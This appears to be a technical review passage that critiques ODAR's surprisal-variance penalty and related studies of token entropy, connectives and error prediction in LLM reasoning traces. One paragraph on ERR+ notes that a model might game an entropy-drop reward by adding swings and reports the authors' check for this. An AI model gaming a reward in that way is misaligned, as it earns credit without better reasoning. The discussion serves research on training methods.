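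These experiments are strong evidence that high-entropy tokens matter as a group, which fits the finding in *Cliff Tokens* (2026) that entropy is often raised at the tokens that trigger mathematical mistakes. But the group includes content choices as well as connectives. In Papamichalis and Ruane's measurements, content was the larger component at most high-entropy positions, even in the distilled model. Wang and colleagues didn't test the connectives separately, so the benefit could come mainly from the other high-entropy tokens.

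*Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead classified tokens by their function. Most tokens used to plan a solution were among the 30% with the highest entropy, but fewer than 10% of the tokens in that group were used for planning. Many of the rest were variations in phrasing or calculation. Rewarding high entropy at every token during training made solutions longer without consistently improving accuracy. High entropy is therefore a poor sign of a change of plan, although a calculation step can still determine whether the answer is right.

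Lists of typical high-entropy tokens can exaggerate the role of transition words. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) and *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) both report mostly transition words. But both list the most frequent tokens, which favors common words over numbers and technical terms that each appear only a few times. The second list also includes only complete English words, so it omits numbers and symbols.

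Papamichalis and Ruane also tested whether surprisal identifies the tokens that a model needs. They deleted half of the tokens in each GSM8K trace by the distilled model and had the model answer from the rest. Accuracy was 20.2% when they kept the most surprising tokens, and 52.0% when they ignored scaffold tokens and kept the most surprising content tokens. Much of this difference came from statements of the final answer that remained in the text. After they removed those statements and the last sentence, accuracy was 8.3% and 12.0%, compared with 12.4% for a random selection of tokens. A random unbroken block of the same length gave 40.5%. Scattered tokens are hard to read even when they are important, but the test provides no evidence that surprisal identifies the essential ones.

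*Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) concludes that researchers have not agreed on whether high-entropy tokens mark real forks or just uncertainty.

### Whether connectives steer what follows

In a small example from Papamichalis and Ruane, a model picks "Wait" or "So" with equal probability, then always answers a after "Wait" and b after "So". All of the entropy, 0.69 nats, is in the choice of connective, and the content part is zero at both steps, even though the connective determines the answer. If the answer were the same after both words, the connective would have the same entropy but would affect only the wording.

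To look for such steering in R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, they tried different connectives at the same position and compared the content tokens that came next. The mutual information between the connective and the next content token was 0.81 nats (interval 0.76 to 0.85), compared with 0.69 nats in the example with "Wait" and "So". The choice of connective therefore considerably affects the next content token.

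This doesn't yet show an effect on the reasoning, because grammar alone could account for some of the 0.81 nats. "Let" often comes before "me" or "x", while "so" often comes before "the" or "we", and the standard list counts all four of those following words as content. Papamichalis and Ruane say the result proves that some information passes from connectives to content but doesn't establish how much passes over a whole trace. Even a value of zero wouldn't rule out steering, because a connective could affect only later tokens.

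High entropy can come from near-synonyms such as "company" and "company's", so a more direct test is to replace a token and see whether the final answer changes. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) did this for a task about matching figures in financial documents. It inserted other probable tokens at the positions with the highest entropy and generated several continuations from each. A position counted as a fork if enough of the continuations ended in a different answer.

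In models trained without direct imitation of human reasoning, the forks were often words such as "but", "if" and "because". In models that had first learned from human explanations, more of the forks were words related to the task, such as "different" and "annual". So connectives can count as forks when the test is whether the answer changes, but how often they do depends on the training. The procedure has no control that keeps the original token and regenerates the rest. If a model gives another answer in 40% of its runs whichever token is at that position, a replacement will seem to have changed the answer in those runs even though it had no effect.

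The punctuation marks that Bigelow and colleagues found among the forking tokens of GPT-3.5 also pass such a test. In one GSM8K problem, the most likely answer depended on whether the model wrote an opening parenthesis or "by". Bigelow and colleagues found at least one abrupt change in the distribution of answers for 27% of GSM8K questions and 30% of questions from AQuA, another set of math problems, but they tested only 30 questions from each set. Not all of these changes happened at connectives.

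The same connective can also serve different purposes. *Oops, Wait* (2026) examined "wait" before and after the point where the probability of the answer jumps. Before the jump, the model typically used the word to extend or reconsider its reasoning, as in "Wait, but in this case". After the jump, the model usually used it to check or restate a solution it already had. A word list can't separate these uses because the token is the same in both.

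The word "wait" also doesn't have to cause the change that follows it. *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (Troitskii, Pal and colleagues, 2025) found features in a model's hidden state that raise or lower the probability of "wait". Intervening on many of these features led to different behavior, such as starting over, recalling facts or double-checking. The word may therefore partly reflect what the model was already likely to do. *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (2026) found that adding contrasting information to the prompt greatly changed the probabilities of "But", "So" and "Wait", but the direction of the change didn't distinguish one kind of token from another.

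Blocking such words does surprisingly little harm. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) discouraged a model from writing them and found almost the same accuracy on MATH-500, with responses about 1,000 tokens shorter. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025) banned words including "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively", and also reports acceptable performance. These results show that words like "wait" can greatly change the length of a trace with little effect on accuracy. Reconsidering a step may still be useful, since the model may do it using other words.

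### From token entropy to surprisal variance

These measurements are entropies at single positions, whereas epistemic dominance concerns the variance of the surprisal of whole texts. If a model samples from the same probabilities that we use to compute the entropies, the mean surprisal of its texts splits into the same three parts, but their shares of the variance could be very different from their shares of the mean.

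Papamichalis and Ruane also report how much each part contributes to the variance of token entropy across positions. For tuned models writing their own traces, the content part accounted for 58–66% of this variance, the two scaffold parts for 15–20%, and covariance among the parts for the rest. This is closer to ODAR's penalty, because the variance of surprisal over a long trace is roughly the variance of token entropy along it plus the average varentropy. But their measure covers only the variance of token entropy, and it pools positions from many traces.

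For whole texts, the share of token-level uncertainty that comes from wording may matter less than how long the effects of wording last. In the earlier model with 2,000 tokens, σ² = 1 and a standard deviation of 0.05 between path means, the between-path share was 83%. If connectives caused 40% of σ², removing their contribution would raise that share only to 89%. If the standard deviation between path means were 0.01 instead, the share would be 17% with the connectives and 25% without them. None of these studies measured the spread between path means, so they can't confirm or refute epistemic dominance.

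These findings undermine the reason for assuming that reasoning dominates. Ma and colleagues treat wording as a small disturbance around a fixed line of reasoning, but connectives and formatting make up a large part of token-level uncertainty in models trained for mathematics. Some of those tokens also influence what comes next, so excluding them from the calculation could also exclude part of the reasoning.

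A "wait" can also start a long check that never changes the answer. As with the short and long methods earlier, the extra length alone adds variance, and whether ODAR would attribute it to wording or to reasoning depends on how a path is defined.

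## Whether surprisal variance predicts wrong answers

Surprisal variance could be useful for predicting wrong answers even if nobody knows how much of it comes from wording, as long as it is higher for wrong answers than for correct ones. Several groups have found that uncertainty along a finished trace helps predict mistakes, but few of their tests isolate the variance, and in some of them correct traces have higher variance than wrong ones.

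Entropix, an open-source project from 2024 that predates ODAR, used the entropy and varentropy of the next-token distribution to decide how to sample each token. It treated low entropy with high varentropy as a branching point worth exploring, whereas ODAR treats high variance as a warning. But Entropix's varentropy is calculated across the candidates for a single token, and ODAR's time variance across the tokens of a finished text.

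### ODAR's own tests

Ma and colleagues compared four rules for choosing between candidate answers. They used MATH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks called BBH, and TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. The accuracies were:

| Rule | MATH | BBH | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest confidence | 94.5% | 89.2% | 79.1% |
| Majority vote | 95.1% | 90.4% | 80.3% |
| Average log probability | 95.8% | 90.7% | 81.2% |
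| ODAR's full score | 96.7% | 91.7% | 82.7% |

The full score beats average log probability by 0.9, 1.0 and 1.5 points. But it adds the variance penalty, divides by the number of characters and adjusts for each model's typical score. The comparison has no row for the same score without the penalty, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the variance. In another appendix, Ma and colleagues credit the adjustment for typical scores with an improvement of 1.5% and cite this same comparison, which has no separate row for that adjustment either. If the adjustment helps that much, it could explain the whole gain.

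The gains are also small compared with the differences in the same method's scores between the paper's tables. Majority voting scores 94.5% on MATH in the main results, 95.1% here, and 86.5% in a comparison with a trained verifier. The full system scores 98.2% in the main results and 96.7% here. On TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions, 1.5 points is about 12 questions.

A worked example shows the two parts of the score separately. The problem is to find the minimum of x² − 4x + 3, which is at x = 2, and the system has six candidates:

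| Candidate | Answer | Surprisal per character | Time variance | Raw score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast model | 2 | 0.18 | 0.025 | 0.1825 |
| Slower model, 1 | 2 | 0.09 | 0.012 | 0.0912 |
| Slower model, 2 | 2 | 0.06 | 0.008 | 0.0608 |
| Slower model, 3 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.120 | 0.4620 |
| Slower model, 4 | 2 | 0.08 | 0.015 | 0.0815 |
| Slower model, 5 | 2 | 0.21 | 0.032 | 0.2132 |

The wrong answer has by far the highest variance, as Ma and colleagues would expect, but also by far the highest surprisal. The penalty, a tenth of the variance, adds at most 0.012 and doesn't change the order of the candidates. Only the slower model's first and fourth solutions could change places, and only with a penalty weight above 3.3 instead of 0.1. A majority vote would also have found the right answer.

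These variances look too small to be typical. At four characters per token, the winning text would have an average token surprisal of 0.24 nats and a standard deviation of 0.09. In the AIME traces that Wang and colleagues measured, about half the tokens had almost no entropy. If half the tokens in the winning text had a surprisal near zero, the variance would be at least 0.058, seven times the listed value. The penalty may therefore matter more for real texts than in this example, which can't show whether the penalty helps.

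Ma and colleagues also examined 100 of the system's wrong answers by hand. In nine cases, one of the candidates was correct but the score preferred a wrong one. They conclude that the score is highly reliable when a good candidate exists. To check that, we would need to know how often the system chose correctly across all questions where it had both correct and wrong candidates. Most of the 100 errors don't help, because no candidate was correct, so any scoring rule would have failed.

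ODAR's candidates also differ from ordinary reasoning traces. Ma and colleagues instruct the fast model to avoid correcting itself, partly because they expect swings in confidence to raise the variance and worsen the score. The published settings also list "Wait" as a stop sequence for the slower model, so its text ends if it writes that word. A variance penalty that works for such texts might do harm in ordinary traces, which sometimes include hesitation, backtracking and corrected mistakes.

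### Smooth steps in uneven traces

Psycholinguists have proposed that people spread information evenly when they speak, an idea called the uniform information density hypothesis. One version assumes that the effort of processing a word grows faster than its surprisal. If effort is the square of surprisal, two 4-bit words take 16 + 16 = 32 units of effort, while a 1-bit word and a 7-bit word take 1 + 49 = 50, although both pairs carry 8 bits.

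In October 2025, Gwak, Son and Kim tested whether good reasoning by a language model spreads information evenly across its steps, in *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning Traces*. They split traces by Qwen3-8B into steps and calculated the average token entropy of each step. From several traces for each problem, they picked the one whose step entropies varied most and the one whose step entropies varied least. On AIME 2025, the most uneven traces were correct 72.2% of the time, the most even ones 64.4%, and an average trace 67.3%. This is the opposite of what ODAR's penalty would suggest.

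But the evidence is thin. The test has 30 problems and Gwak and colleagues report an average over three runs, so the gap between uneven and even traces is seven answers out of 90. The gain over the best rival method, which scored 68.9%, was 3.3 points. They report it as 4.9 points, but that is the gain over an average trace.

A longer paper that Gwak and colleagues posted the same month under the same title added a second measure, the number of abrupt jumps between neighboring steps. A jump is a change in entropy that lies more than three standard deviations from the trace's average change. The abstract of its first version praises uniformity, although in most of the main comparisons the traces that were uneven overall did better. The revised version, *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning*, describes successful traces as smooth from step to step but uneven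 overall, and adds a third model. Averaged over its four mathematics tests, the accuracies were:

| Model | Average trace | Most uneven | Most even | Fewest jumps | Most jumps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 37% | 43% | 30% | 43% | 28% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 29% | 28% | 29% | 33% | 29% |
| Qwen3-8B | 53% | 53% | 52% | 55% | 50% |

Having few jumps was a more dependable sign of a correct answer than unevenness. Traces with the fewest jumps scored higher than those with the most in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and test, and tied in the other two. Uneven traces scored higher than even ones in 7 of the 12, and for the Llama model they scored lower on three of the four tests. Outside mathematics, uneven traces scored higher in all six comparisons on science questions and law school admission tests. On one set of logic puzzles, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 62% with the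 most uneven traces and 46% with the most even.

The direction of the relationship between variance and accuracy may also depend on difficulty. In the first version of the longer paper, traces with low surprisal variance were more accurate by 2 to 5 points on the three easiest of five levels, while those with high variance were more accurate by 2 points on the two hardest. High variance was therefore, if anything, a good sign on hard problems, which fits poorly with Ma and colleagues' assumption of epistemic dominance for rigorous problems.

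But these results don't directly contradict ODAR, because Gwak and colleagues compute variance from the entropy of whole steps rather than the surprisal of tokens. They also rescale each trace so that its lowest step entropy is 0 and its highest is 1, which removes the size of the swings. A trace whose step entropies alternate between 0.1 and 0.2 gets the same variance as one whose entropies alternate between 1 and 2, although the second trace's raw variance is 100 times larger.

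Rescaling can reverse which of two traces has the higher variance. A trace with 99 steps of equal entropy and one spike has a rescaled variance of about 0.01, however high the spike is. A trace of 100 steps whose entropy falls steadily has a rescaled variance of about 0.085. By Gwak and colleagues' measure, the trace with the spike is more even, but ODAR's penalty could be much higher for it.

They also tried to change the pattern by prompting two models to explain their reasoning to a listener. The traces became more uneven overall and had fewer jumps, and both changes brought them closer to the pattern of successful traces. But accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 67% to 63% for Qwen3-8B and from 41% to 37% for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. These drops are small for 30 problems, but they don't support the idea that the pattern itself improves reasoning.

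### Uncertainty trace profiles

Grünefeld and colleagues (May 2026) kept more of the shape of each trace. They measured the uncertainty at every token and summarized it with five features:

- the average over the first quarter of the trace
- the average over the middle half
- the average over the last quarter
- the slope of a straight line fitted to the whole trace
- r², the share of the variance that this line accounts for.

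They did this for three measures of uncertainty. They call two of them aleatoric, the entropy and p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the chosen token. The third was their gradient-based estimate of epistemic uncertainty, which reflects doubt about the model's weights. They calculated each measure for both the next token and the final answer, which gave 30 features.

A simple classifier then used the features to predict whether the final answer was correct. The table gives the AUROCs on GSM8K and on ProntoQA's logic problems. The single-measure columns use only the uncertainty about the next token:

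| Model | GSM8K, all features | GSM8K, entropy | GSM8K, epistemic | ProntoQA, all features | ProntoQA, entropy | ProntoQA, epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.783 | 0.717 | 0.778 | 0.799 | 0.811 | 0.712 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.758 | 0.684 | 0.757 | 0.550 | 0.532 | 0.512 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.807 | 0.788 | 0.738 | 0.519 | 0.544 | 0.517 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 0.786 | 0.703 | 0.736 | 0.672 | 0.664 | 0.504 |
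| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.727 | 0.723 | 0.549 | 0.657 | 0.600 | 0.528 |

The profiles clearly helped predict wrong answers on GSM8K, but on ProntoQA they were barely better than guessing for two of the five models. Grünefeld and colleagues describe the epistemic features as slightly weaker than the aleatoric ones. That is true on ProntoQA, but on GSM8K the epistemic features beat entropy for three of the five models.

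Epistemic uncertainty about the next token was higher on incorrect traces than on correct ones, but epistemic uncertainty about the final answer was lower. Grünefeld and colleagues suggest that the model takes poorly supported steps toward a wrong answer that resembles its training data. If so, a rule that simply penalizes epistemic uncertainty could favor some wrong answers, even if the uncertainty is estimated well.

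In most cases, the uncertainty also fell less steeply along incorrect traces than along correct ones. A sentence in the paper's discussion mistakenly says the opposite, but the detailed results agree with the abstract. Trace length could explain part of this difference. If a short and a long trace both start at 1 nat and end near zero, the short one has the steeper slope per token, and long solutions on GSM8K are more often wrong.

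The AUROC was still as high as 0.801 on GSM8K using only the first 300 tokens. Grünefeld and colleagues suggest stopping bad traces early and restarting them. But 300 tokens may be most of the trace for a model that writes short solutions.

They generated one trace per question, always taking the most probable token, so all these figures compare traces for different questions, but ODAR has to choose between answers to the same question. As Bulut's classifier showed, a score can do well across questions and still be no better than guessing within one. The trace profiles haven't been tested on multiple answers to the same question.

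Another problem with variance scores is that peaks in uncertainty at formatting can outweigh the peak at a mistake, because variance squares the distance from the mean. In one of the paper's examples, Qwen3 was asked how much more likely one outcome of a die was than another. In one trace it correctly took the difference between the probabilities and answered 25%, but for a reworded version it took the ratio and answered 200%. Uncertainty rose to about 2.4 times the local average where Qwen3 chose the ratio, but the highest peaks in both traces were at the opening and at the heading before the final answer.

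### Falling entropy in correct traces

In August 2026, Jiang, Wang and colleagues reported in *ERR+* that token entropy drops more often and by larger amounts in correct traces than in incorrect ones. In their plot of traces on AIME 2024, smoothed entropy fell more sharply for the correct group. They pooled traces from all the problems, so easy problems probably make up more of the correct group, as in the studies that compare different questions.

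They turned this observation into a training reward that gives the model a bonus when its answer is correct. The bonus is proportional to the sum of all drops in entropy from one token to the next (ignoring the first 0.01 nats of each), divided by the logarithm of the length, up to a fixed maximum. Despite its purpose, this sum mostly measures fluctuation. The total of the drops minus the total of the rises equals the entropy at the first token minus the entropy at the last, which is a few nats at most. A trace with hundreds of nats of drops therefore has almost as many nats of rises. For example, entropies of 2, 0, 2, 0, 2 and 0 contain 6 nats of drops, while a single descent from 2 to 0 contains only 2.

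Jiang and colleagues knew that a model might exploit the bonus by creating swings. They found that rises and drops stayed about equal and that reversals per trace on GSM8K fell from 1,013 with ordinary reinforcement learning to 610 with the new method. But the traces also shrank, from 2,281 to 1,324 tokens, so reversals per token rose slightly, from about 0.44 to 0.46. The check shows that the model didn't learn to add many more swings, but not that the swings became more meaningful.

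The training, with a second phase that rewards short answers, raised the average accuracy of R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B over five tests from 63.0% to 66.1% (the mean of four runs), compared with 64.2% for ordinary reinforcement learning. Another method, PEAR, which penalizes high average entropy during reasoning, lowered average accuracy by 4 to 5 points for two Qwen3 models but raised it slightly for two distilled models. Neither the training nor PEAR penalizes variance, but the results suggest that letting a model be uncertain for part of a trace can be better than discouraging uncertainty everywhere.

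### Trend and fluctuation

A steady fall in surprisal raises the time variance, just as random fluctuation does. A linear fall of d nats in expected surprisal over a trace adds d²/12 to the variance. Suppose surprisal in one trace falls linearly from 1.2 nats per token to zero, so its mean is 0.6 and its variance is 1.2²/12 = 0.12. In another trace, surprisal fluctuates with the same mean and variance but no trend. If the two texts have the same number of tokens and characters, ODAR gives them the same score, even though the first resembles the correct traces in these studies and the second resembles the incorrect ones.

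The unit of measurement determines which of the two effects dominates. Suppose a trace has the same fall of 1.2 nats plus independent fluctuation with a variance of 1 per token. Averaging over steps of 100 tokens divides the fluctuation by 100 but leaves the trend almost unchanged:

| Unit | Variance from trend | Variance from fluctuation | Share from trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single tokens | 0.12 | 1 | 11% |
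| Steps of 100 tokens | 0.12 | 0.01 | 92% |

This could explain why high variance is a good sign in one study and a bad sign in another. Gwak and colleagues measure variance across steps, where the trend contributes more, while ODAR measures it across tokens, where short fluctuations contribute more. One check by Gwak and colleagues fits this explanation. When they cut traces into blocks of 2,048 tokens, which average out most short fluctuations, the uneven traces did better in eight of nine comparisons, including all three for the Llama model. When they cut at words such as "but" and "wait", uneven traces did better in four comparisons, worse in three and equally well in two. Each comparison used only 30 problems and one run, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

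A researcher could separate the two effects by fitting a line to the surprisal and calculating the variance around it. The features that Grünefeld and colleagues used come close, because they include r², the trend's share of the variance. The remaining fluctuation would still be ambiguous, however. Gwak and colleagues note that high entropy can reflect useful exploration or confusion, and low entropy can reflect justified confidence or a premature choice. A falling trend is ambiguous too, since a model can become steadily more certain of a wrong answer.

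### Prediction without epistemic dominance

Even a perfect predictor of mistakes wouldn't show that reasoning accounts for most of the variance. Suppose a model takes a correct or a wrong path with equal probability and then writes 1,000 tokens with independent surprisals. The table shows two ways in which the wrong path could differ from the correct one, whose tokens have a variance of 1:

| What differs on the wrong path | Within-path term | Between-path term | Between-path share | AUROC of time variance |
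|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean surprisal is 0.2 nats higher per token | 1,000 | 10,000 | 91% | 0.5 |
| Variance is 1.5 per token instead of 1 | 1,250 | 0 | 0% | almost 1 |

In the first case, epistemic dominance holds, but the time variance can't identify mistakes because it is the same on both paths, though the mean surprisal could. In the second case, the time variance identifies nearly every mistake, even though the between-path term is zero. The AUROC would be the same whether the extra variance on the wrong path came from uncertainty about the next equation or about the choice between "but" and "however".

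A researcher could test whether the variance helps by generating many traces per question with an open model and choosing among them by mean surprisal, with and without the variance penalty. Both versions should use the same normalization, and a rule based only on length should serve as a baseline. If the penalty improved the choice, that would justify using it, but nested sampling would still be needed to measure how much of the variance lies between reasoning paths.
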